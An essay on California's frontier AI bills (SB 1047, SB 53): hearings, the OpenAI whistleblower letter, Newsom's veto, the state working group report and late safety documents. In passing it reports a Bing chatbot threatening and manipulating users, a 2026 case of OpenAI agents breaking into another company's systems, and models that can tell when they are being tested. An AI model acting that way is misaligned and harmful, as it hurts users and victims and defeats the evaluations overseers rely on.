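Most of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned issues other than developers' failures. On June 18 Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce objected to arbitrary thresholds, severe penalties, liability for what others did with a model, and the requirement to build in a full shutdown capability before training. The other opposing witness, who ran a weather forecasting company in San Diego, accepted that the bill did not cover his models but feared that rules for large developers would reduce investment and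 affect the small companies that build on their work. He wanted the state to outlaw harmful uses of AI and not regulate the underlying mathematics.

Supporters answered these objections with details and estimates. Wiener said that only the Attorney General could sue and that the bill was narrower than existing liability law. Painter estimated that the safety tests took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. Evidence of a developer's misconduct would not have settled any of these questions about enforcement, liability or the burden of testing.

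One of the opponents' drafting complaints did lead to a change. The Chamber of Commerce coalition had argued in April that developers could not judge whether a model was safe before training it, because they would have to train it to test it. Senate staff replied that the bill only asked developers to determine whether they could make such a judgment, and let them proceed with safeguards if they could not. When the coalition repeated the complaint about a later version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the bill put developers in an impossible position and removed the exemption based on the early judgment. This change did not give the coalition what it wanted, because every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks.

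### What legislators asked

On June 18, no legislator asked for an example of misconduct. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin came closest to questioning the need for the bill. She noted that many opponents called it premature because the risks were not yet known, and asked Wiener, "What do you think the harm is in waiting?"

Wiener had an obvious opening to cite a named developer's failure, but he didn't. He answered that the technology industry habitually asks legislators to do nothing until harm has occurred, and that the result had been a "complete disaster on data privacy" and the present problems with social media. His evidence was a pattern from older technologies, and he named no company from those fields either. The privacy example could also suggest that named scandals help pass laws, since Cambridge Analytica played a part in California's own privacy law, but Wiener used it as a reason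 not to wait for the next scandal.

Irwin also asked how the state would hire technical experts, how long safety tests take, what would happen if AI development slowed, and whether Congress was working on something similar. Josh Hoover asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. Patterson wanted more time to hear from the companies affected, though he told Wiener, "I don't think what you're trying to accomplish is crazy."

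The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed the problem premise more openly than anyone. She said the question for legislators was "do we wait until the harm exists, which is the current model of law", or use the chance to prevent a catastrophe. In effect, she conceded that legislatures normally act on demonstrated harm, but argued for an exception because these harms would be so large. She also said nobody had told her they objected to the bill's definition of critical harm, and took this as a sign of agreement about what the state should prevent. She argued from codification too, pointing out that many of the Chamber of Commerce's members already assessed risks and that European law would require more of them than SB 1047. Daylami replied that her side had not had time to compare the amended bill with the European act, but had heard that the bill went further in some respects.

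### The votes

The Senate passed the bill in May, with only one senator opposed, before the OpenAI employees published their letter. The vote is therefore the best evidence from 2024 that legislators would support a frontier AI bill without first hearing a prominent accusation. The evidence is imperfect because senators follow the news, and a vote in the first house commits them less than a final one. Wiener had also promised the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would keep revising the bill, so some senators may have voted for it mainly to keep it moving.

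Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed nine organizations against it in April. By June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19, plus two that would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. The new opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the National Federation of Independent Business, whose members are small firms. If the sponsors were losing support, the reasons were costs and liability.

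On June 18 the bill had five votes in favor when Bauer-Kahan left the roll open for absent members. It went on to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, where on July 2 Wiener accepted changes to its enforcement provisions and whistleblower protections. In his opening statement there, he denied a rumor that developers could go to prison if their models caused unexpected harm. He said the bill's perjury clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government, as with a driver's license application.

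On August 15 the bill moved to the Assembly floor after clearing what *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) called a key legislative hurdle. The Assembly passed it later that month, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments and sent it to Governor Newsom.

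## Former OpenAI employees and SB 1047, May to September 2024

Less than a week before the Assembly's final vote on SB 1047, two former OpenAI employees wrote a letter accusing the company of poor safety practices. The bill's sponsors had avoided making such accusations against named developers in committee, and the letter is the clearest use of named failures in the campaign for the bill. Complaints from OpenAI's staff had begun three months earlier and had probably already changed one part of the bill.

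### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI would lose equity worth up to millions of dollars unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong later said the company had removed these terms, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In July a group of former employees nevertheless asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements.

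The first reports appeared within days of the Senate's vote on May 21. Some senators may have seen them, but Senator Scott Wiener had written the bill long before.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had resigned earlier that year. He told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. In June he and more than a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about the risks. They also argued that whistleblower laws offered little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to let employees report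 concerns anonymously to independent experts.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from this letter. Those paragraphs criticize "AI companies" in general. But the committee described the signers as current and former OpenAI employees, leaving out the Google staff, so a legislator who read the analysis would probably have thought of OpenAI. The Vox report, by contrast, described a particular practice at one company.

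### The whistleblower amendment

The disclosures can't be why SB 1047 included whistleblower protections in the first place, because Wiener told the committee on June 18 that the protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning". Under the version before the committee that day, a developer could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General about a violation of the bill, or retaliate against them for doing so.

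The disclosures may explain why the protections grew. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand them. The privacy committee approved the bill 8 to 0, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 9 to 1 on July 2, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). By August, according to The Markup, the bill would let employees tell the Attorney General or the labor commissioner about any AI model capable of causing critical harm. They would no longer have to believe that the company had broken the law. This was close to what the "Right to Warn" signers had said was missing.

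Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements.

Bauer-Kahan's explanation is open to some doubt. She gave it in August, after the OpenAI story had become well known, and her committee's June analysis did not mention exit agreements or say why the protections should grow. California's Silenced No More Act already let workers speak about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so legislators could have thought of a similar rule for AI without hearing about OpenAI.

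Even so, the committee asked for the change within weeks of the disclosures, the change addressed a gap the employees had described, and the chair credited complaints like theirs. The disclosures probably caused the change, or at least influenced its timing and content. This is some of the best evidence from 2024 that a named developer's conduct affected a frontier AI bill.

OpenAI's conduct may not have made the bill more likely to pass. The whistleblower protections were among its least disputed parts. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters to legislators, while opponents concentrated on testing and compliance costs. Bauer-Kahan also didn't need to accuse OpenAI herself, because journalists and former employees had already named it. In her reported explanation, she spoke of industry insiders in general.

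### Five charges against OpenAI

Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had been on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses on August 22. They gave the letter to Politico first, according to Business Insider. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the final version the next day, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) records. The committees had finished with the bill before the letter arrived, so the letter could affect only the floor votes and the governor's decision.

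Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They supported this with five accusations.

In its exit agreements, OpenAI had demanded that the former employees give up the right ever to criticize the company or risk losing millions of dollars in vested equity. They cited Vox for this, but they were also describing their own experience. OpenAI's statement that it had removed the terms implies that the terms had existed.

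**Early use of GPT-4 in India.** The former employees wrote that GPT-4 was deployed too early in India, in "direct violation" of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. They cited a June New York Times article for which Kokotajlo had been a source. In the version that The Markup published, Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand Indian users in 2022 without approval. Microsoft and OpenAI may therefore have shared responsibility, but the letter's charge names only OpenAI. When asked about Kokotajlo's comments, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues, which does not address what happened in India.

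OpenAI had supplied technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to manipulate them. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited reports of this by Time and the New York Times from early 2023. Their accusation against OpenAI is weak because they did not say what the company should have done differently as a supplier.

The former employees quoted OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls", from Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, and contrasted it with a New York Times report of a major breach. They also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security, and linked to press coverage of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

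The former employees said that prominent safety researchers, including co-founders, had left OpenAI. They quoted the former head of the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans, who had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and linked to posts by Jan Leike, who resigned in May. Altman responded at the time that Leike was right that OpenAI had more to do. The quoted passage describes no particular incident, so this charge depends on trusting Leike's judgment.

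Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted the India release and the security breach with Altman's Senate testimony, but both events came before he testified. The events may show that he gave senators too favorable a picture, but they can't show that OpenAI broke a promise he made to them. Saunders and Kokotajlo didn't accuse OpenAI of breaching its White House or Seoul commitments, but they argued later in the letter that SB 1047 would make the company prove it was keeping them.

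### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

The bill's testing and security duties would not have applied to the models in the letter, because developers had trained them with too little computing power. The table therefore shows what the bill would have done if the same thing had happened at a developer that had used enough computing power for the duties to apply. It uses the June version of the bill, but for exit agreements it also takes into account the later expansion of the whistleblower protections.

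| Conduct | Closest provision | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements | Employees may report dangers to the state | Partly. It protected reports to officials but did not give employees a right to criticize the company in public |
| Release without internal approval | Developers must follow their own safety protocol and assess a model before release | Yes, if the protocol required the approval |
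| A chatbot that threatens users | Developers must guard against critical harm | No, unless the threats pointed to a risk of mass casualties or damage on the scale of $500 million |
| Security breach | Developers must protect models from theft and unauthorized access | Only if the breach exposed the model or showed that its protection was inadequate |
| Dismissal over security concerns | Developers may not punish employees for reporting to the Attorney General | Probably not, if the employee complained only inside the company |
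| Departures of safety staff | None | No |

Kokotajlo thought that the bill would have prevented the release in India or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because GPT-4 was too small for the testing duties to apply. The expanded reporting right applied only if a model could cause a critical harm, which the committee considered unlikely for GPT-4. His point is stronger as a prediction about larger models. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he told CalMatters in the interview that The Markup published. SB 1047 would have made following those procedures a legal duty. It would also have required developers to report a critical failure of their controls within 72 hours if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

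Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of the incidents had caused catastrophic harm. They wrote that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, not because companies had processes that could handle one. The letter therefore depends on the hazard argument, since a reader who doubts that future models will be dangerous can accept all five charges and still see no need for the bill.

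The sponsors had to explain why developers' promises were not enough, and in June Wiener argued that nobody knew who would run these companies in the future. For readers who already took the danger seriously, Saunders and Kokotajlo added a more concrete reason than the sponsors had offered by charging that one company had already failed to follow its own procedures. Their argument depends on disputed facts about that company, while Wiener's applies to all developers.

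### OpenAI's opposition and the contrast with Anthropic

The letter was a response to one that OpenAI had sent Wiener the day before. In it, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave these reasons:

- Chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, so federal agencies should handle them. If states compete for the few available experts, every agency will have less expertise.
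- Different laws in different states would hold back innovation and make it harder for the United States to lead on global standards.
- Engineers and companies might leave California. Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had warned that companies might also stop releasing models there.
- The White House had already obtained voluntary commitments and issued an executive order, and Congress was considering several bills.

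Kwon added that states could still regulate things like deepfakes and bias in hiring. None of these arguments depends on OpenAI's own safety record, so he did not need to defend it.

Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This was a slight overstatement, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a new state board, though he did not dispute the safety protocols.

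Saunders and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of bad faith. They wrote that Altman had asked Congress for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They also quoted an earlier assurance that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", taken from the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. They answered the warning that developers would leave by noting that OpenAI had said the same about the European Union's AI Act and had stayed.

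OpenAI could reply that it supported regulation at the federal level. In his letter, Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He described one as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, another as widening access to AI development and the third as supporting AI education. None of those descriptions includes a safety duty on developers, which lends some support to the charge of inconsistency. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that leaders in Congress had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed any.

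This charge, however, concerns OpenAI's lobbying rather than its safety practices, and a company can be inconsistent about regulation while testing its models carefully. The codification argument can be made with a list of every developer that made a promise, but an accusation of hypocrisy has little effect unless it names the company.

OpenAI's public reply dealt only with the bill. A spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The article reported no response to the five charges.

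Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic by comparison. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic had written to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on July 23 that it could support the bill if Wiener amended it. Among other changes, it wanted him to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications and set up a system for accrediting auditors. After the amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill was probably beneficial overall and presented "a feasible compliance burden". Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but thought it had raised specific concerns and negotiated in good faith.

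Anthropic's position was useful evidence for supporters because it showed that a direct competitor of OpenAI, which the bill would also bind, expected to be able to comply. That answers an objection about cost better than any account of OpenAI's misconduct could. But the comparison also shows why some campaigners would rather not choose a target, since Saunders and Kokotajlo, both critics of OpenAI, ended up recommending its competitor's conduct in support of a law meant for both companies. They had not compared the safety records of all the developers. Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, but Saunders and Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI because they had worked there and could describe it from experience.

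### The September statement

A much larger group of insiders supported the bill without accusing anyone. On September 9, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said in a joint statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They considered it feasible for companies to test for such dangers and safeguard against them, and they asked Newsom to sign the bill.

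This is the hazard argument again, and it carried weight because the people making it helped build the models. Their employers were named only to identify the signers. Current employees had an obvious reason not to accuse their own company, and staff from four competing developers would probably have struggled to agree on which one to blame. Leaving out accusations may have allowed so many of them to sign.

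Neither approach persuaded Newsom. As Broad-Cavanagh (2024) pointed out in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, his veto also ended the bill's protections against retaliation. The amendment that OpenAI's former employees had probably helped bring about therefore never took effect.

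## The veto and the state's evidence report, September 2024 to June 2025

Before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, he had received an accusation from the two former OpenAI employees and an argument about AI's hazards from the larger group of AI company staff who signed the September statement. His stated reasons for the veto are the best guide to what kind of evidence he thought was missing.

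### What Newsom asked for

Newsom accepted more of the supporters' case than his veto might suggest. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Supporters apparently did not need to show him that a disaster had happened, let alone that a particular company was at fault.

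Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would hold a large model to stringent standards even when it performed the most basic functions. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

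Newsom then said he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but he was presumably asking for measurements of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. The California Governor's Office (2025) later described the work he had commissioned as covering frontier models and their capabilities and risks.

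A series of tests in which each new model found more software flaws than the last would be evidence of this kind, but proof that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would not be. Such proof also wouldn't answer Newsom's objection about the bill's scope, because a scandal at a large developer can't show that small models are safe.

Newsom referred to misconduct only once, when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", describing what a law should do to future offenders. He didn't name a developer, suggest that one had already offended or complain that supporters had failed to find one that had.

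On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its assessment of threats that generative AI could pose to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties (California Governor's Office, 2024). He was therefore willing to sign a law about a possible catastrophe when its purpose was to study the danger.

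### The letter from eight members of Congress

Newsom's language about evidence resembles that of the bill's critics in Congress. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House urged him to veto the bill: Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). They objected that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes. They also feared it would damage California's economy and discourage developers from sharing their models openly.

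A risk is demonstrable rather than hypothetical if it has already caused harm. Deepfakes count as a demonstrable risk, whether or not the software's developer broke a promise, because people have already used them to hurt others.

Four days later, after the Assembly had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. To reduce the risk of biological or chemical weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them.

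Two of the bill's opponents did support its whistleblower protections, "especially given recent reporting". Their footnote cites a July Washington Post article about a complaint that OpenAI had illegally barred employees from airing safety risks. The reports about OpenAI thus gave them another reason to favor the part of the bill that dealt with the alleged misconduct, though they still opposed the bill as a whole. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked the members who had sought the veto to lead on passing the provisions they had said they liked.

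In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident, in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. The San Francisco news site Mission Local then asked the eight signers about their letter. Lofgren and Khanna said they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna repeated that regulation belonged at the federal level. Most of the others declined to comment or did not respond.

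### Whether industry pressure explains the veto

Newsom may have given in to the technology industry and used the lack of evidence as a respectable excuse for the veto.

Google opposed SB 1047. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition that included the trade association asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Three days later, other technology groups warned of harm to innovation, the state's economy and national security in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024). Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Roll Call reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thanked him afterward for siding with economic growth over "safetyism".

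Senator Scott Wiener considered Newsom's stated reasons for the veto incoherent. According to Wiener's office, he responded that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Wiener also said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill.

Newsom's reasons for the veto included the concern that a law aimed at the biggest developers gives the public a false sense of security. His signing of SB 53 in 2025 also casts doubt on that reason, because SB 53 is aimed at the biggest developers too. Its lighter burden on companies is a more plausible reason for his change of mind than its scope.

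Other facts fit less well with the view that industry pressure led to the veto. Some of the opposition came from outside the large companies. Mozilla, for example, feared that developers of open-source models would be liable for what other people did with them. Newsom also wrote that there was a problem to solve and that a California-only approach might well be warranted, which rejected two of the opponents' most useful arguments. A governor who only wanted to please the industry could have left regulation to Congress, as Lofgren and OpenAI had recommended.

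The resemblance to the congressional critics' language is harder to interpret. On August 7, Lofgren had written to Wiener that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Newsom used the same words in his veto message when describing the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. If he or his staff borrowed them, it may have been because the argument persuaded them or because they wanted to satisfy an ally.

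The two readings can both be partly true, and neither implies that the bill was vetoed because supporters lacked a named developer's failure to cite. If Newsom meant what he wrote, he wanted evidence about capabilities and risks. If pressure led to the veto, misconduct could have helped supporters only by weakening the opposition, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal seems to have done with California's privacy initiative. There is no sign that the accusations against OpenAI had a similar effect in the five weeks before the veto.

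### The Working Group and its idea of evidence

In September 2024 Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on rules for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had criticized SB 1047 (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*), so the bill's supporters had some reason to expect an unfavorable report.

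The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued its final report on June 17. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state draws on developers' expertise but makes sure others can check their claims.

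Much of the report concerns what should count as evidence. In medicine, policymakers often rely on randomized trials, but Bommasani and colleagues considered the science of testing AI too immature for a similar standard. They therefore accepted a wider range of evidence, including historical comparisons, computer simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They argued that policymakers need not wait to observe harm when they can reliably predict it, as they can with the damage a nuclear weapon would do.

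The report allows for risks that are supported by evidence but have not yet caused harm. This partly answers the complaint from Lofgren and her fellow congressional critics, who had contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones as if every risk had to be one or the other.

### Tobacco, oil and a student's computer worm

The report describes corporate misconduct at length, but in other industries. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for work that made the science look unsettled. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 1998, after lengthy litigation, the four largest companies agreed to a settlement that required them to pay at least $200 billion over its first 25 years.

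Bommasani and colleagues described a similar gap between private knowledge and public statements in the energy industry. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change. Six months earlier, an engineer had told the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

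The California Report on Frontier AI Policy cited named failures by tobacco and oil companies, which understood their products' dangers before legislators did and could not be made to share what they knew. From these cases it concluded that governments should require disclosure early and have independent experts verify it. It expressly declined to suggest that AI companies had the same motives, noting that many AI developers had called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

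A campaigner can use the comparison in the same way, to explain why disclosure should be mandatory without alleging that any AI developer has hidden anything. Wiener did something similar when he cited the technology industry's record on privacy. But an opponent can reject the comparison, as some commenters on the draft did. They argued that AI companies had been more cooperative because they already published safety reports and invited outsiders to test their systems.

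In the report's third main case, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all internet-connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the security weaknesses he had exploited remained. Experts had warned about such weaknesses years earlier, and the government had responded to individual incidents without fixing the underlying design. A campaign that wants rules for every developer could use this case as an example of how little can change when attention focuses on one culprit.

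### The evidence dilemma

The report adopts the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report for the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Waiting is especially risky if AI capabilities improve in sudden leaps.

The dilemma affects some risks more than others. The International AI Safety Report found clear evidence that AI was already contributing to scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias and violations of privacy. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems was growing but incomplete. Some experts expected societal-scale harm from this second group of risks within months, while others thought it was decades away. In a background paper for a hearing, even the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who had recommended strengthening SB 1047, called the risks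 of frontier models "for the moment, speculative and remote", though possibly catastrophic.

Bommasani and colleagues responded by recommending laws that produce evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results and report harmful incidents to the government. Independent researchers could examine models without fear of losing access to them, and employees could report dangers. These laws would help officials learn sooner about a large danger, while imposing relatively little burden if the danger proved small.

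This changes the role of the problem premise, which holds that legislators act on demonstrated problems. Missing evidence normally counts against a bill, but it can support one that requires the people who have the evidence to share it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) connected this idea to the veto, writing that Newsom had stressed the need to address the evidence dilemma. Newsom had not used the term, but his message fits it.

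### Developers as witnesses

The section of the report on developments since the veto comes closest to the trajectory analysis that Newsom had requested. Much of its evidence of danger comes from the developers' own safety documents:

- OpenAI rated its models' risk as medium for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy in February 2025. Its warning that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats came in April, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The company expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold soon.
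- Anthropic reported in February that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. The company required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May it disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary.
- Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the early warning about cyberattacks that the Assembly committee later cited. Google also thought that new versions might reach the critical level within a few months, meaning that they could cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more.

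Bommasani and colleagues named all three companies here as sources with unusually good access to the facts, and accused none of them. They cited Google's model card only for its findings about cyberattacks, although critics had complained that Google published it late.

Like the executives' signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, such testimony is hard for a trade association to dismiss as science fiction. A company can hardly dispute its own test results. Because three competitors reported similar concerns, a campaigner doesn't need to single one out, and a legislator can't easily dismiss the problem as peculiar to one company.

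The evidence is still modest. OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied only two assessments, a few months apart, and the companies used their own scales. The report acknowledged that no common standards existed for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do. It also warned that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so the tests might understate the danger. Anthropic could not rule out a need for safeguards, which is weaker than finding that the model was dangerous. These documents make the risk less hypothetical, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

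### What the warnings leave unproved

A developer's warning can also help opponents of a law. Anthropic anticipated a danger, disclosed it and added safeguards, all without a frontier AI law. Opponents can fairly present this as voluntary safety policies working as intended. Test results show why safeguards matter, but they don't establish why companies' promises are not enough, a question SB 1047's sponsors also faced.

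The state's report criticizes developers' conduct mainly with evidence about the industry as a whole. It cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced those risks. The report also quotes an accusation from earlier research that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. Neither criticism depends on singling out a company. But a low transparency score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the company may never have promised to disclose the missing information.

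The California Report on Frontier AI Policy was much more cautious about individual developers. It cited the "Right to Warn" letter as the work of current and former employees of frontier AI companies, without mentioning OpenAI. It came closest to criticizing a named developer when it discussed OpenAI's o3, which the research organization Epoch had assessed on a mathematics benchmark before the model's release. The report said this incident showed the need for clearer rules on outside testing, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong or who was at fault.

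They also wrote that "only time will bear out" whether developers' public declarations would be matched by real accountability. Some people who commented on the draft had asked whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. The final report does not list which commitments each developer had kept.

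## Models released without safety documents, February to August 2025

While the state's working group prepared its report, journalists and watchdog groups were already checking whether developers kept their promises. Between February and August 2025, they accused OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of publishing promised safety documents late or not at all. These were the named failures that supporters of SB 53 could most easily cite.

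Most of the accusations rested on two promises. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of their safety tests. In the Seoul text, published by the UK government, they promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Neither promise had a deadline. The Seoul text set one only for safety frameworks, which were due by the February 2025 summit in France.

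| Case | Release | Safety document | How well the charge holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | Late by industry custom, but no deadline broken |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16, with details on April 28 | Late by custom; arguable breach over outside testing |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | Weak, unless the model was at the frontier |
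| xAI's safety framework | Promised by May 10 | August 20 | Strong |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | None at launch | Strong as criticism, though the promise had no date |

### OpenAI's deep research

Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers on February 2 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025). OpenAI published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool from the $200-a-month Pro plan to its $20 plan (Willison, 2025).

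Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted that the launch came without a system card or even a brief account of adversarial testing. The blog post *We're in Deep Research*, which quotes him, calls the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments.

OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had conducted "rigorous safety testing" before giving Pro users access. If so, OpenAI had most of the relevant information at launch and could have published at least a summary.

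OpenAI rated the model's risk as medium in every category it tracked, the highest rating at which its policy allowed deployment. Paying customers used the model for more than three weeks while the public had no system card containing this information.

The charge is fair as a complaint about timing, but OpenAI did publish a report and had never promised to do so on the day of release.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

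Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 as an "experimental" model, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published on April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that this appeared to violate Google's White House and Seoul promises and a G7 code of conduct. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

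Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had given a fuller explanation on April 3. According to TIME's later summary, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback, improves the model, and publishes the model card when the production version launches. But a few days before Doshi spoke, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

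The first card appeared on April 16, with a version of the model that Google called a "preview". Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found the card's safety information "meager".

Other critics thought the delay was part of a longer pattern. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, questioned Google's commitment to timely safety reports (Dataconomy, 2025). Google had last published results from dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

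On April 28, Google added 17 pages detailing its evaluations. It reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

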